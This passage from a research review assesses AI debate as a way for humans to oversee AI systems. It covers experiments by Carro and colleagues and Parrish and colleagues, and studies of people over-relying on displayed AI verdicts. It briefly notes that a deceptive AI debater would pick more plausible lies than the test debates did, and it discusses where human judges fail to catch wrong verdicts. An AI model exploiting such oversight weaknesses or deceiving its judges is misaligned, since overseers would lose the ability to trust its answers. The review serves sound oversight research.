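Carro and colleagues also instructed LLMs to hold a false general belief, to imitate a mistaken person. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the models were told to answer from the assigned belief but to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept the belief may just have been following instructions.

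### Why an early test found nothing

In 2022 the evidence looked much worse for debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 people 90 seconds to answer a question about a roughly 5,000-word passage. Some had only the passage, some also had short quotations selected for each of two answers, and some had the passage, the quotations and a written argument for each answer. Paid writers wrote the arguments, and their bonus was five times as large when a judge chose a wrong answer as when a judge chose a right one.

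| What people had | Accuracy, by type of question |
|---|---|
| Passage | 62.5–70.2% |
| Passage and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Passage, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The quotations helped, but the arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues suspected the arguments didn't help because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out what was wrong with the other's case. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 people said they mistrusted the arguments and had either stopped using them or never started.

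The debates by Claude Opus 4.5 included rebuttals over three rounds, and readers had no 90-second limit. But rebuttal may not be the whole explanation, because a two-turn follow-up by the same group also found no benefit. Time pressure seems to have mattered little, since pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave similar results.

A more likely explanation is that the later readers started with less information. In 2022, readers had the passage and the best quotations from it before they saw an argument. Readers in the newer experiments knew little about mirror molecules or nuclear fusion, and the debate was their only source of facts. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. But no group in their experiments received the same facts in a neutral summary, so some or all of the ten-point gain could come from the facts rather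 than from the contest between the debaters.

Their debates may also have been easier to judge than those an overseer would face. A debater defending a false statement also had to argue from the false general belief, which in one case meant denying that any reliable supersonic aircraft had existed. A reader who had heard of Concorde could dismiss this at once. In the original proposal, each system chooses its own answer, and a deceptive system would choose a more plausible lie. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them. Their questions concerned single facts, whereas judging whether a software change is safe takes several steps of reasoning.

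### Whether a displayed verdict would help

None of these judges saw an argument graph, a computed verdict or an explanation of one, so the gain from reading a debate is not evidence for or against any of the three. A reader who also had a dispute tree might do better than 59 per cent.

Readers who see a verdict beside a debate might skim the exchange, find that the winning side sounds reasonable, and agree, but nobody appears to have tested this on debates. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found something similar when people checked the accuracy of sentences written by an AI system. People relied too much on an AI fact-checker when they saw its label, explanation and confidence. Showing only its search results and quoted evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped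 helping, and the more leading displays made them less accurate. By analogy, a graph that does not mark which arguments the rule accepted might be safer than one that does.

Showing two answers instead of one may not be enough to prevent this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people answering questions the model was unsure about saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but did not rise significantly on questions it got wrong.

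Other evidence favors giving people a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied time-critical medical decisions. Experts were more accurate with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI support, but the summary alone had no significant effect. The study suggests that a recommendation may prompt people to reconsider when it conflicts with their own view. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions when people got the evidence without a recommendation. So an engineer who has read the software debate and thinks the change is safe might learn more from an unexpected "rejected" verdict than from the graph alone.

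Average accuracy would be a poor test here because it doesn't show whether readers catch wrong verdicts. Suppose a rule gets 75 of 100 debates right, readers on their own get 59 right, and their mistakes are unrelated to the rule's. If readers see the verdict and always follow it, their accuracy rises to 75 per cent, but they catch none of the 25 wrong verdicts. Readers who judge alone would disagree with about 15 of those 25, but also with about 31 of the 75 right ones. Their disagreement is therefore more useful as a reason to re-examine a debate than as a reason to overturn its verdict.

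A better experiment would give everyone the same debates and verdicts but vary when the verdicts appear. Half the readers would see each verdict from the start, and the other half only after committing to their own answer. If a displayed verdict stops people from thinking a debate through, those who see it from the start should accept wrong verdicts more often.
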